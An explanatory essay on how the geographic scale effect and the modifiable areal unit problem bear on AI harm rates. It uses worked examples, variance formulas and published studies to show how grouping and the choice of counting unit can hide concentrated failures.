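# How averaging AI safety results hides rare, concentrated failures: what geography's scale effect predicts for reported harm rates

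## Harm rates, averages and the scale effect

A harm rate is the share of counted cases in which an AI system produced a specified harmful or undesired behaviour, such as giving instructions for a weapon or encouraging self-harm. AI developers usually report harm rates as averages over thousands of test prompts or months of use. Geographers have known since the 1930s that merging small areas on a map into larger ones tends to make uneven data look more even, which they call the scale effect. This effect gives some reason to expect that an averaged harm rate can look low even when nearly all the failures come from a few kinds of use.

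In an invented example, an AI system has a harm rate of 0.01%, or one in 10,000 conversations. The failures might be spread evenly across all subjects. Or they might occur only in conversations about medicine doses in one less common language, which make up 0.1% of all conversations and go wrong one time in ten. The harm rate is the same in both cases, because a tenth of 0.1% is 0.01%. But in the second case, people asking about doses in that language face a risk a thousand times higher than the reported rate, and everybody else faces none. The fix would probably differ too. Evenly spread failures would require a change to the system's general training, whereas the dose problem may need only better data in one language.

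A case is the thing counted once in a harm rate. Here it is a conversation, but it could also be a single response, a prompt, or a user in a week. A group is a set of cases reported together, such as a topic, a language or a week, and it is the counterpart of an area on a map. The pooled rate is all failures divided by all cases, ignoring groups. If group $g$ has $n_g$ cases and a harm rate of $r_g$, the pooled rate $R$ is

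$$R = \frac{\sum_g n_g r_g}{\sum_g n_g}$$

This is an average of the group rates, weighted by group size. Many different sets of group rates give the same $R$, so the pooled rate alone is not enough to tell the two situations above apart. It also follows that redrawing the groups can change the $r_g$ but not $R$.

Risk can also vary within a group. Language models normally pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a harmless answer on the first try and a harmful one on the fifth. The per-prompt risk is the probability that one response to a given prompt is a failure. The tail is the few prompts, users or periods with the highest risk. A hot spot is a group or set of prompts whose harm rate is far above the pooled rate, as with the dose conversations.

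### The modifiable areal unit problem

The scale effect is one part of what geographers call the modifiable areal unit problem, in which results from area data depend on how the areas are drawn. Statistical offices mostly publish census, health and voting data for areas rather than individuals, partly to protect privacy. The boundaries of those areas are often artificial, and governments redraw them. This is where the word "modifiable" comes from, according to Wong (2004) in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)*.

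The scale effect is the change in results when the same data are grouped into fewer, larger areas. The zoning effect is the change in results when the areas stay the same size but their boundaries move.

Wong illustrates the scale effect with Washington, D.C., which the 2000 census divided into 433 small "block groups" nested inside 188 larger "tracts". The standard deviation of the non-white share of the population (roughly, how far a typical area lies from the average) was 0.344 across block groups and 0.327 across tracts. Merging areas averages their values, so it removes more variation when neighbouring areas differ more. The drop in Washington was only about 5%, presumably because adjacent block groups had similar non-white shares. A merged area's rate also has to lie between the rates of its parts, so merging can lower the highest rate on the map but cannot raise it.

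In the same example, Wong took the unweighted mean of the non-white share across areas and got 0.718 for block groups, 0.724 for tracts and 0.561 for the city's 27 zip codes, against 0.692 for the city as a whole. The means differ because each gives a thinly populated area as much weight as a crowded one. Weighting by population would bring all three to about 0.692, so they don't contradict the claim that $R$ never changes. A developer who averages harm rates across topics without weighting them will likewise get a number that depends on the list of topics.

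Geographical Referencing Learning Resources, a set of teaching materials, illustrates zoning with unemployment rates in 16 small areas. One way of merging the areas into four produces similar rates, so unemployment looks even across the region. A different grouping into four produces a much wider range of rates and a visible concentration of unemployment.

Tuson, Yap and colleagues (2019), in *Incorporating geography into a new generalized theoretical and statistical framework*, measured how much the choice of boundaries affects which areas stand out in real data. They mapped mental-health visits to emergency departments in Perth, crime in London and low income in the US state of Georgia. For each place they drew 100 different sets of boundaries, aiming for the same population in every area (10,000 people in Perth, 8,000 in the other two). They built the areas from small fixed units, so they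 could follow each unit from map to map. When a unit fell in an area with an unusually high rate (or, in Georgia, an unusually low income) under one set of boundaries, it did so again under another set only 65% of the time in Perth and London and 74% in Georgia, even though the visits, crimes and incomes were the same on every map. A list of a city's worst areas therefore depends partly on where the boundaries are drawn, and I see no reason why a list of a chatbot's worst topics would be different.

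### Gehlke and Biehl, Openshaw and Taylor

Gehlke and Biehl found the scale effect in 1934, and Openshaw and Taylor named the wider problem in 1979. Both pairs studied correlations rather than rates. A correlation coefficient runs from −1 (one quantity falls in a straight line as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to +1 (both rise together in a straight line).

Gehlke and Biehl correlated juvenile delinquency with monthly rents across census tracts, then merged the tracts step by step and recomputed the coefficient each time. It was −0.502 with 252 areas, −0.667 with 100 and −0.763 with 25. The underlying data had not changed, but the correlation appeared about 50% stronger. Reynolds (1998) recounts in *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics* that a second series in the same work began at −0.563, weakened, and then strengthened to −0.621.

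Openshaw and Taylor correlated the Republican share of the vote with the share of elderly residents across the 99 counties of Iowa and found a coefficient of 0.347. They then combined the counties into six larger areas in several ways that an analyst might choose. The congressional districts gave 0.265, and a division into urban and rural types gave 0.862. They also used a computer to search through possible groupings. With 72 areas, they found coefficients from −0.579 to 0.927, and with many of the smaller numbers of areas, they reported coefficients from −0.999 to 0.999, nearly the full possible range. Some of those extremes may come from groupings that no one would use as districts, since Openshaw and Taylor did not screen them for realism. But even the six-area groupings, which an analyst might plausibly use, gave coefficients ranging from weak to strong.

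### Density, votes and a random grid

In *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science*, Lee, Rogers and Soifer (2025) examined the familiar claim that densely populated places in the United States vote Democratic. Within each state, they correlated population density with the Democratic share of the 2020 presidential vote, using seven kinds of unit, including towns, counties, school districts and congressional districts. The correlation was generally positive, but its strength varied a good deal by unit. Across congressional districts, it ranged from nearly −1 in Idaho to nearly +1 in Minnesota and Louisiana.

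The Idaho figure deserves little weight because Idaho has only two congressional districts, and a correlation computed from two points can only be −1 or +1 (or undefined, if the points are level). The comparison is more reliable with counties, because most states have many of them and politicians do not currently manipulate their borders. Lee and colleagues found large differences between states at the county level too.

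They then ran a simulation, which has the advantage that the true pattern is known. They filled a grid of 100 by 100 cells with random data. Each cell held three variables, and each variable was 0 (no event), 1 (event) or missing. They merged the cells into square blocks of 4, 16, 25 and 100 cells to change the scale, and shifted the blocks east or south by one cell at a time to change the zoning. The online appendix to *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science* gives the results for each variable. For one of them, in the version where every combination of values was equally likely, they were as follows:

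| Cells per block | Blocks with data | Mean rate | Standard deviation | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,721 | 0.506 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 2,483 | 0.510 | 0.331 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 16 | 625 | 0.507 | 0.159 | 0.091 | 1.000 |
| 25 | 400 | 0.507 | 0.129 | 0.118 | 0.889 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.506 | 0.066 | 0.338 | 0.698 |

The mean hardly changed, while the standard deviation fell to about an eighth of its starting value and the highest and lowest rates moved closer to the mean. Moving the boundaries of the 100-cell blocks had a smaller effect, with the highest block rate ranging from 0.639 to 0.708.

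The data in this grid were random, so the high rates in small blocks were due to chance, not real hot spots. With about 67 observed cells in each of the largest blocks, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.06, close to the 0.066 in the table. Merging blocks removes noise as well as real differences, so a fall in spread is not by itself evidence that real differences have been averaged away.

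Correlations between the three variables behaved less regularly. They started near zero in the single cells, then rose or fell as the blocks grew or shifted. Part of this is again chance, since two unrelated variables will typically show a correlation about 0.1 away from zero across 100 blocks. Regression results were also unstable. In the version with unequal probabilities, one variable had a significant negative association with the outcome in the single cells and a significant positive one in most of the merged maps. Lee and colleagues also compared pairs of maps to see whether a finding on one would hold on the other. In one of their settings, nearly a third of the pairs disagreed.

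### What merging does to relationships

Lee and colleagues, following a 1995 simulation study by Amrhein, hold that the most important effects of the problem lie in the relationships between variables, not in the mean or variance of any single variable. A harm rate is a single variable, so the effect that bears on it most directly is the shrinking spread between groups. Geographers worry less about this effect than about changed correlations, which can reverse a conclusion, because the loss of spread is easier to foresee. It always goes in one direction, and its size can be calculated from a formula for the variance.

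An AI developer may want to know whether longer conversations go wrong more often, and may check by comparing average length with harm rate across topics or weeks. The answer could then depend on how the developer groups the conversations.

The textbook expectation is that a relationship between two variables will look stronger in coarser data. Mennis (2019), in *Problems of Scale and Zoning*, describes this as a general tendency and attributes it to smoothing, since merging areas hides the variation within them. Wong's Washington data fit this pattern, with a correlation between the numbers of white and elderly residents of 0.280 across block groups and 0.325 across the larger tracts. This seems hard to reconcile with the simulation by Lee and colleagues, in which the correlation moved in no consistent direction.

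The definition of the correlation coefficient helps here:

$$r_{xy} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)}{s_x s_y}$$

The numerator is the covariance, which measures how far the two variables move together, and $s_x$ and $s_y$ are their standard deviations. Merging regions shrinks both standard deviations and usually the covariance too. The correlation gets stronger if the standard deviations shrink faster than the covariance, and weaker if they shrink more slowly. Reynolds tested this on artificial maps of 400 regions, merging them at random 1,000 times. The outcome depended on how strongly the variables were related at the start and how closely neighbouring regions resembled each other. When neighbours were equally similar on both variables, the average correlation stayed close to its original value. When they were more similar on one variable than the other, correlations tended to rise from a moderate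 starting value of 0.4, as expected from textbooks, but did not always rise from 0.8.

Reynolds also built an artificial version of the Iowa data with the same starting correlation of 0.347. In one of the more extreme cases, after the 99 counties were merged into ten regions, the correlation averaged 0.22 across runs, but single runs ranged from −0.76 to 0.90. It's therefore a fair guess that larger areas give stronger correlations on real maps, where neighbours usually resemble each other somewhat, but I wouldn't apply this as a rule to chatbot data.

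### From map areas to AI failures

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that an individual has the characteristics of its group. It includes assuming that a relationship found across groups also holds across the individuals in them.

In Mennis's example from south-eastern Pennsylvania, a map of the five counties around Philadelphia shows each county as uniform, with a Hispanic share of no more than 12%. A map of the much smaller census tracts shows Hispanic residents concentrated in the south of Chester County and in north-eastern Philadelphia, with few in many other places. The standard example for relationships between variables is Robinson's 1950 study of race and illiteracy in the United States, which found a correlation of 0.203 across individuals, 0.773 across states and 0.946 across the large regions that the census calls divisions. Someone who reads a pooled harm rate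 of 0.01% as the risk that each user faces commits the same fallacy, and in the dose example that figure is wrong for every user.

The ecological fallacy is related to the modifiable areal unit problem but distinct from it. The fallacy is drawing conclusions about individuals from group data. The modifiable areal unit problem applies even when someone only wants to compare groups, because there may be several reasonable ways to define the groups.

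Applying these findings to AI harm rates is an inference by analogy. The studies above concern residents, voters and simulated grid cells, and no published study appears to have tested the scale effect on a language model's harm rates. The arithmetic carries over safely, because a pooled rate is a weighted average of the rates of its parts and lies between the lowest and highest of them, whether the parts are census tracts or topics. But geographic studies can't show whether AI failures cluster enough for this to matter, and prompts don't have neighbours in the way that city blocks do.

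Geographers have no general solution either. Wong recommends repeating an analysis with several sets of areas and reporting the range of results. Tuson and colleagues want researchers to work at the smallest meaningful scale because, they argue, estimates of association from anything larger are biased. Lee and colleagues disagree that smaller units are automatically better, since very small ones add artificial variation. They would prefer researchers to justify their choice of unit using the theory they are testing.

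The objection to very small units is strong when failures are rare. If the risk is one in 10,000 everywhere and a developer splits the conversations into groups of 500, about 95% of the groups will contain no failures. A group with one failure will show a harm rate of 0.2%, twenty times the pooled rate, and will look like a hot spot by chance.

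## What coarser grouping does to a harm rate

Larger groups remove hot spots that arise by chance, but they can also hide real ones. How much they hide depends on how similar the merged cases are.

Suppose an AI system has 1,000,000 conversations in a month, and its developer sorts them by topic into 1,000 groups of 1,000 (real topics would vary in size, but equal groups simplify the arithmetic). The system fails in 100 conversations, all in one group. That group has a harm rate of 10%, the other 999 have a rate of zero, and the rate across all conversations is 0.01%.

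### The pooled rate does not change

If groups $g$ and $h$ merge, the rate of the new group is

$$r_{gh} = \frac{n_g r_g + n_h r_h}{n_g + n_h}$$

The new group's size times its rate is $n_g r_g + n_h r_h$, the number of failures in the two old groups combined. Merging doesn't change the total number of failures or conversations, so $R$ stays the same however many times the developer merges groups.

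For instance, merging the bad group with nine clean ones gives a group of 10,000 conversations with a harm rate of 1%, a tenth of the bad group's rate. But the merged group holds 1% of all conversations, up from 0.1%, so it still contributes 0.01 percentage points to the pooled rate.

The proof requires weighting each group by its number of cases. Duque, Laniado and Polo (2018), in *S-maup*, tested what happens without this weighting. They filled artificial maps of 25 to 900 areas with random values and merged the areas into larger regions, in 30 random ways per map. Each region took the plain mean of its areas, and all regions counted equally, regardless of how many areas they contained. The overall mean could therefore change, but a standard statistical test found a significant change in at most 0.12% of the runs, probably because a region's size was unrelated to its values. AI developers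 can't assume the same is true of their topics, since the riskiest may well be among the smallest.

### Averages that give every category equal weight

A developer could report the million conversations in two categories. The bad group has 1,000 conversations and a harm rate of 10%, and everything else has 999,000 conversations and a rate of zero. The pooled rate is still 0.01%, but the plain average of the two category rates is 5%, which is 500 times higher.

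If the developer splits "everything else" into nine categories of 111,000, the plain average drops to 1%, because only one category in ten has any failures. With the original 1,000 equal groups, it drops to 0.01%. The system's answers are the same under all three groupings. The 5% figure is the risk for a person who picks one of the two categories by coin toss and then a random conversation within it, but nobody uses a chatbot that way.

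The error can also run in the other direction. If all 100 failures had occurred among the 999,000 other conversations, the plain average would have been 0.005%, half the pooled rate. In general, if $\bar r$ is the plain average of the group rates and $\bar n$ the average group size, then

$$\bar r - R = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(n_g, r_g)}{\bar n}$$

The unweighted average of the groups' harm rates overstates the pooled rate when smaller groups tend to have higher rates, and understates it when larger groups do. The two are equal when group size and harm rate are uncorrelated.

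In machine learning, the plain average over categories is called a "macro" average and the pooled figure a "micro" average. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, gives an example in which a classifier gets 80 of 100 items right across three classes. The pooled score is 80.0%, but the macro average of recall (the share of each class's items that the classifier gets right) is 74.4%, because the classifier finds only half the items in one class.

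Safety researchers use equal weights too. *RePolicy* (2026) tests safeguards that monitor AI agents for unsafe behaviour, and its overall score is the plain average of six benchmark scores. The benchmarks range from 289 to 2,653 examples, so an example in the smallest counts roughly nine times as much as one in the largest. The scores measure detection rather than harm rates, but the weighting problem is the same.

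*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) averages detection scores equally over 15 categories of harmful input so that rare but critical threats count as much as common ones. In a pooled score, a category with 0.1% of the cases could go from perfect to useless and lower the total by only 0.1 percentage points. Equal weights only partly fix this. If the score in one of the 15 categories fell from 0.90 to 0.30, the equal average would fall by 0.04, and a gain of 0.05 in each of the other 14 would more than cancel the drop.

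No other choice of weights solves this. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that, for any weighted average of two or more scores with positive weights, one system can beat another on the average while doing worse on whichever score matters most. Let system A score 0 on the critical dimension and 1 on everything else. If the critical dimension has weight $w$, A's average is $1 - w$. Let system B score $b$ on everything, where $b$ is between 0 and $1 - w$. A then has the higher average, although B is better on the critical dimension. With two equally weighted dimensions, for example, A averages 0.5, while B averages 0.4 if it scores 0.4 on both. The paper recommends checking the critical requirement separately and using the average only to rank systems that pass.

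*Gate AI* (2026), which describes a security benchmark for language models, reports both the pooled and the equal-weight score and treats a large gap between them as a sign of differences between data sources that need a closer look. This check is useful and easy to run, but it misses some cases because the gap depends entirely on the covariance between group size and harm rate. When the million conversations are split into 1,000 equal groups, the two averages are equal even though every failure is in one group.

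### How fast the differences shrink

The size of the smoothing follows from a formula for the variance of an average. Let each case have a risk $x_i$, which for a conversation is the probability that it contains a failure. Let $s^2$ be the variance of that risk across all cases, $m$ the number of cases in a group, and $r$ the correlation between the risks of two cases in the same group. (Without a subscript, $r$ is this measure of similarity and not a harm rate.)

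The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. A group has $m$ cases, each with variance $s^2$, and $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of different cases, each with covariance $rs^2$. Dividing the sum by $m$ to get the mean divides its variance by $m^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar x) = \frac{1}{m^2}\left[m s^2 + m(m-1) r s^2\right] = \frac{s^2}{m}\left[1 + (m-1) r\right]$$

If $r$ is 0, the variance is $s^2/m$, as it would be if a developer assigned conversations to groups at random. Making the groups 100 times as large then cuts the standard deviation of the group rates to a tenth of what it was, so with large enough groups, the rates are almost the same.

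If $r$ is 1, the bracket equals $m$ and the variance is $s^2$ for any group size. All the cases in a group have the same risk, so averaging them does not reduce the variance. A developer who merged only topics with identical harm rates would lose no information about risk.

Most real groupings fall between the two, and even a small $r$ matters when groups are large. With $r = 0.01$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the bracket is about 101, so the variance between groups is about 101 times what random groups would show. Their standard deviation is about $s/10$ rather than $s/100$. If $r$ stayed at 0.01 as merging made the groups larger, the variance would level off at $0.01s^2$.

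$r$ usually falls as groups get broader, because broader groups take in less similar cases. Suppose that each of the 1,000 conversations in the bad group has a 10% risk of harm and every other conversation has zero risk. With groups of 1,000, $r$ is exactly 1. Merging the bad group with nine clean ones to make a group of 10,000 lowers $r$ to about 0.1, and with groups of 100,000 it is about 0.01.

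#### Evidence from maps

The simulation by Duque and colleagues agrees with the formula. Merging areas changed the variance far more than the mean, and it changed the variance less when neighbouring areas had similar values. *Area homogeneity and the Modifiable Areal Unit Problem*, by Holt, Steel and Tranmer, likewise attributes the scale effect to shared influences that make people in the same area more alike than people picked at random.

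Duque and colleagues also used 2011 census data on 688,310 workers in South Africa, which they averaged over 206 municipalities, 52 districts and 9 provinces. For years of schooling, the results were:

| Areas | Mean | Standard deviation | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 206 municipalities | 9.95 | 0.81 | 11.87 |
| 52 districts | 10.06 | 0.61 | 10.99 |
| 9 provinces | 10.00 | 0.44 | 10.59 |

A district contains about four municipalities. If these had been grouped at random, the standard deviation would have halved to about 0.41. It fell only to 0.61, which by the formula corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.4 between municipalities in the same district. For provinces, with about 23 municipalities each, the same calculation gives an $r$ of about 0.25. These figures are rough because the areas differ in size, but $r$ is well above zero and falls as the areas grow.

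#### Evidence from language models

AI failures can cluster within groups, such as the responses to a single prompt. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports 41,944 responses by seven language models to 6,000 prompts. Another language model, acting as a judge, labelled 1,535 of the responses (3.7%) harmful. These came from only 509 prompts, whereas about 1,380 prompts would have drawn at least one harmful response if the failures had been scattered at random.

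If each prompt is a group of seven responses, the published counts limit $r$ to between about 0.35 and 0.65. Besides the totals, those counts include 18 prompts on which all seven models failed and another 43 on which only the three Gemma models failed. The limits hold however the remaining failures were distributed.

This $r$ is the correlation between recorded outcomes (harmful or not), whereas the one above was between risks. The formula works for both, but chance makes outcomes less alike than the risks behind them. For instance, every conversation in the bad group of 1,000 has the same risk, but only one in ten fails. In that example, the correlation between outcomes in the same group is only about 0.1, compared with 1 for the risks.

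A topic would almost certainly have a lower $r$ than a single prompt, since it contains many different prompts. The figure also depends on the test set. In this one, 53% of the prompts were labeled "malicious", and such a mixture will tend to show larger differences between prompts than ordinary use would. Still, these counts are hard to reconcile with the idea that failures are spread evenly across what people ask.

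### One million conversations at four scales

Suppose the developer investigates any group whose harm rate is above 0.5%. The developer then merges the topics into broader ones, ten at a time, until there is only one group left:

| Conversations per group | Number of groups | Worst group's rate | Pooled rate | Standard deviation between groups (percentage points) | Groups above 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
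| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 0.01% | 0.32 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.10 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0 | 0 |

The worst group always contains the same 100 failures, so its failure rate is 100 divided by the group size. The alarm goes off as long as that group has fewer than 20,000 conversations. At 10,000, the developer still gets a warning, but it covers ten of the original topics instead of one, and 99% of the conversations in them are fine. At 100,000, the rate falls to 0.1% and the developer gets no warning.

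The standard deviation falls by a factor of a little over three at each of the first two steps. This is roughly the square root of ten, the factor the formula gives for merging ten unrelated groups. At the last step it drops to zero because only one group is left.

The result would be different if the failures were less concentrated. Suppose ten of the original topics had ten failures each, a rate of 1%. All ten would set off the alarm. If the developer merged those ten topics into one group, it would also have a rate of 1% and would set off one alarm. If each topic went into a different group of 10,000 instead, each group would have a rate of 0.1% and none would set off the alarm. The failures and the group size are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how similar the merged topics were.

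So a limit such as 0.5% means little without a stated group size. Lowering the limit as the groups grow would help, but to catch the bad topic in a group of 100,000, the limit would have to be below 0.1%. The developer couldn't use that limit for groups of 1,000, because a single failure would give a rate of 0.1% and exceed it.

The advice to check critical requirements separately from the average has the same problem unless each requirement covers a narrow enough category. A developer who promises a harm rate below 0.5% for "medical questions" can keep the promise even if one kind of medical question gets a harmful answer one time in ten.

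How much this matters depends partly on whether people care about the average or the worst group. *SHARP* (2026), a method for measuring social harm in language models, starts from the premise that worst-case failures drive that harm more than average behaviour does. If that premise is right, merging groups dilutes the more important figure, the worst group's harm rate, while leaving the average unchanged.

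### Which changes are certain

Some of these changes hold for any data if the developer merges whole groups without moving the boundaries between them. As with merging areas on a map, the highest group rate cannot rise.

The number of groups above a fixed limit, such as 0.5%, cannot rise either, because a merged group above the limit must contain at least one original group above it. The share of groups above the limit can rise, however. In the example, it rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100 at the first step, so a chart showing the percentage of topics with problems would make the system look worse.

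Merging groups cannot increase the variance between them, as long as it is weighted by cases. The total variance in risk is the variance between groups plus the variance within them, and merging moves some of it from the first part to the second. In the example, all of the variance is between groups when they are groups of 1,000, but in groups of 10,000 about 90% of it is within groups and can't be detected from the group rates alone.

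Merging groups can raise the standard deviation if the groups aren't weighted by number of cases. For example, if nine of ten equal-sized groups have a harm rate of zero and the tenth has a rate of 10%, the standard deviation is 3 percentage points. Merging the nine groups with a zero rate leaves two groups, at 0 and 10%, and raises the unweighted standard deviation to 5 points. The weighted standard deviation stays at 3 points because the merged groups had identical rates.

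These results say nothing about the amount of smoothing. If $r$ is high, a developer can merge a good deal and lose little.

### Correlations are harder to predict

The correlation between a harm rate and another variable, such as conversation length, can rise or fall as groups get coarser, just as correlations did in the geographers' studies.

Steel and Holt (1996), in *Rules for Random Aggregation*, found that the expected correlation stays the same when areas are equivalent to randomly formed groups of people. Any single result will be less reliable because it rests on fewer groups. Systematic changes come from groupings that aren't random, such as grouping by topic.

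In the example, coarse grouping can make the sign of the correlation between harm and conversation length arbitrary. With groups of 100,000, there are ten groups and only one has any failures. The correlation is positive if the conversations in that group are longer than average and negative if they are shorter. Because 99% of the group's conversations come from the 99 clean topics that the developer merged with the bad one, those topics largely determine the sign, even though the system never failed in any of them.

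Tuson and colleagues built an artificial map on which this happens. In the smallest areas, two variables had no significant association. Merging the areas one way produced a clear negative association (slope −0.86), and merging them another way produced a clear positive one (slope 0.535).

Tuson and colleagues found a more regular pattern in their real data. They estimated how mental-health emergency visits in Perth vary with an area's socioeconomic rank, using many different sets of areas, and the largest estimate was 56% greater than the smallest. For crime and deprivation in London, the difference was 45%. These are big differences, but the estimates changed fairly smoothly with the size of the areas, so the researchers could fit a curve through them. A developer who measures a correlation at several group sizes may therefore be able to predict it at other sizes. But Wong says that the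 direction of change is unpredictable when switching between different ways of dividing the same city.

The amount of merging also matters. Duque and colleagues estimated the effect of schooling on wages across the 206 South African municipalities, then re-estimated it after randomly merging them into 136 regions, repeating this 1,000 times. The new estimates all fell within the original 95% confidence interval. With only 52 regions, the estimates were more scattered and further from the original. Merging 206 topics into 136 may therefore have little effect on the correlations a developer finds, but the developer probably shouldn't trust any correlation found after merging them into a handful.

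### The headline rate

The scale effect does not predict a lower headline rate. A developer who publishes one figure for all conversations will publish 0.01% whether its internal records have 1,000 topics or none, so it would be wrong to accuse that developer of using broad categories to lower the figure. Narrower categories would not raise it, but they would show the 10% rate in the affected topic.

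If a headline rate does fall from one report to the next, the cause must be something else. The system may have improved, or people may have started using it for safer things. The developer may also have averaged the categories equally and then changed the list of categories, or changed what counts as one case. (Counting users instead of conversations, for example, can push a rate up.)

As the dose example showed, the pooled rate is the same whether failures are concentrated or scattered, but the rates for small groups differ. If the 100 failures fell at random across the million conversations, about 905 of the 1,000 topics would have none, about 90 would have one, and about five would have two or more. The worst topic would probably have a failure rate of 0.2%, compared with 10% if all the failures were in one topic.

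## Choosing what counts as one case

Merging groups does not change the pooled rate, but changing what counts as one case can change it greatly. The rate usually rises as the case gets bigger.

Suppose 1,000 people each have five conversations with a chatbot in a week, and the chatbot gives five responses in each conversation. Ten of the 25,000 responses fail. The developer can report the share of responses that failed, or an any-failure rate, which is the share of larger cases, such as users, that contain at least one failure.

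| Case | Number of cases | Ten failures, ten users | Ten failures, two conversations of one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 25,000 | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Conversation | 5,000 | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| User in a week | 1,000 | 1% | 0.1% |

The rate per user is 25 times the rate per response when failures are scattered across users, but only two and a half times as high when they are bunched in one user.

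### Matching the case to the harm

Counting responses makes sense when each bad answer does its own damage. If a shop uses a model to write product descriptions and some contain false safety claims, a hundred bad descriptions are roughly a hundred times as bad as one. The expected number of failures is then the number of responses times the average risk. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) gives this formula assuming that responses fail independently. Independence matters for the number of people affected, but the formula needs only the right average risk, because expected values add whether or not failures cluster.

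Counting each prompt as one case suits misuse in which a person can try again. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one usable answer, so a prompt should count as a failure if it ever produces one. The resulting failure rate is meaningless without the number of tries. A prompt with a 1% risk of failure per try will fail at least once about 3% of the time in three tries and 63% of the time in 100. Broadwater gave four models the same 90 safety prompts, first with three responses per prompt and then with up to 100. Every model had fewer failure-free prompts in the longer test. Some drop was inevitable because prompts had more chances to fail.

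A whole conversation is the better unit to count as one case when harm builds up over several turns. A chatbot might go along with a user's delusion a little further each time without giving any single response that a reviewer would mark as a failure. The reviewer then has to judge the conversation as a whole, and nobody can calculate the share of conversations that fail from the share of responses that fail. For AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, the equivalent unit is one complete attempt at a task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, object that a single score doesn't show whether an agent behaves consistently when it repeats a task.

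Counting users in a week shows how many people a problem reaches. It also suits harms such as emotional dependence, which may be visible only across many conversations.

### How fast the any-failure rate rises

If each of $n$ responses has an independent risk $p$ of failure, the chance that all of them are fine is $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

$$A = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If the risk per response is 0.01%, $A$ is about 0.1% for ten responses, 1% for 100, 9.5% for 1,000 and 63% for 10,000. When $np$ is small, $A$ is close to $np$, so doubling the number of responses nearly doubles $A$.

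When a developer counts a user's 26 responses as one case and scores it by the worst outcome, one failure counts as much as 26. This has the opposite effect to the smoothing that comes from merging groups.

The formula overstates the any-failure rate when some users face more risk than others. Suppose every user gets 26 responses in a week and the average risk stays at 0.01% per response:

| Who faces the risk | Risk per response for them | Users with at least one failure |
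|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.01% | 0.26% |
| 1% of users | 1% | 0.23% |
| 0.1% of users | 10% | 0.094% |
| 0.01% of users | 100% | 0.01% |

The expected number of failures is the same in every row. The last column falls because a second failure for the same user does not add another affected user.

A more gradual version uses the beta distribution, a family of curves for risks between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and a mean of $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. If the risks follow such a curve, the any-failure rate over $n$ tries is

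$$A = 1 - \prod_{j=0}^{n-1} \frac{\beta + j}{\alpha + \beta + j}$$

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) applies the same formula to the chance that a model solves a coding problem at least once in several tries. The study ran 16 models five times on each of 99 problems and found $\alpha$ and $\beta$ far below 1, so a model solved most problems either nearly always or nearly never. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$, for example, the average chance of success on one try is 50%, but the chance of at least one success in five tries is only 59%. If every problem had a 50% chance of being solved on each try, the chance of at least one success in five would be 97%. The study measured coding success rather than harm, but the same gap would appear if a model's harmful failures were this polarised.

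A simpler relation holds for any pattern of failures. If $R$ is the failure rate per response, $\bar n$ the average number of responses per user and $f$ the average number of failures per affected user, then

$$A = \frac{\bar n R}{f}$$

Both sides count the affected users as a share of all users. If every user has the same number of responses, $f$ lies between 1 and $n$, so $A$ lies between the response rate $R$ and $nR$.

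When some users send many more messages than others, the share of users who see a failure can be lower than the share of responses that fail. If one user sends 901 messages and gets 90 bad answers, while 99 others send one message each and get none, 9% of responses fail but only 1% of users see a failure. A developer whose failures come mostly from a few very heavy users would get a lower rate by counting users instead of responses.

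### OpenAI's figures for sensitive conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives rates by message and by user for the same kinds of event, so the relation can be tested on real data. The company estimated that about 0.01% of messages, and about 0.07% of users active in a given week, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These are rates of signs in users, not rates of harm, because a message can show such signs and still get a good answer.

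The missing quantity is the number of messages per user. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that by July 2025, 700 million users on consumer plans were sending 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each.

If every message had the same 0.01% chance of showing these signs, about 0.26% of users would show them in a week. OpenAI's figure is 0.07%, roughly a quarter of that. 0.01% of 18 billion messages is 1.8 million, and 0.07% of 700 million users is 490,000, so there are about 3.7 flagged messages per flagged user, compared with almost exactly one if they were evenly spread.

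The 3.7 depends on several assumptions:

- The July counts still fitted when OpenAI made its estimates. Gizmodo's *OpenAI data shows hundreds of thousands of users display signs of mental health challenges* used a later figure of 800 million users and got 560,000 people, which lowers the ratio to 3.2. But that sets a newer user count against the older message count. If messages had grown in step with users, the ratio would still be 3.7.
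- A flagged user is anyone with at least one flagged message. OpenAI does not specify this. If its analysts instead looked for a pattern over several messages, they may have left out users with only one, and the ratio would be too high.
- The percentages refer to messages that users send, on the same consumer plans. If OpenAI also counted the chatbot's replies, the total number of messages would be larger and so would the ratio.

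Rounding matters more than any difference in user counts. A figure published as 0.01% could be from 0.005% to 0.015%, and 0.07% could be from 0.065% to 0.075%, so the ratio could be from about 1.7 to 5.9. Even 1.7 is well above one, so some clustering remains if the other assumptions hold.

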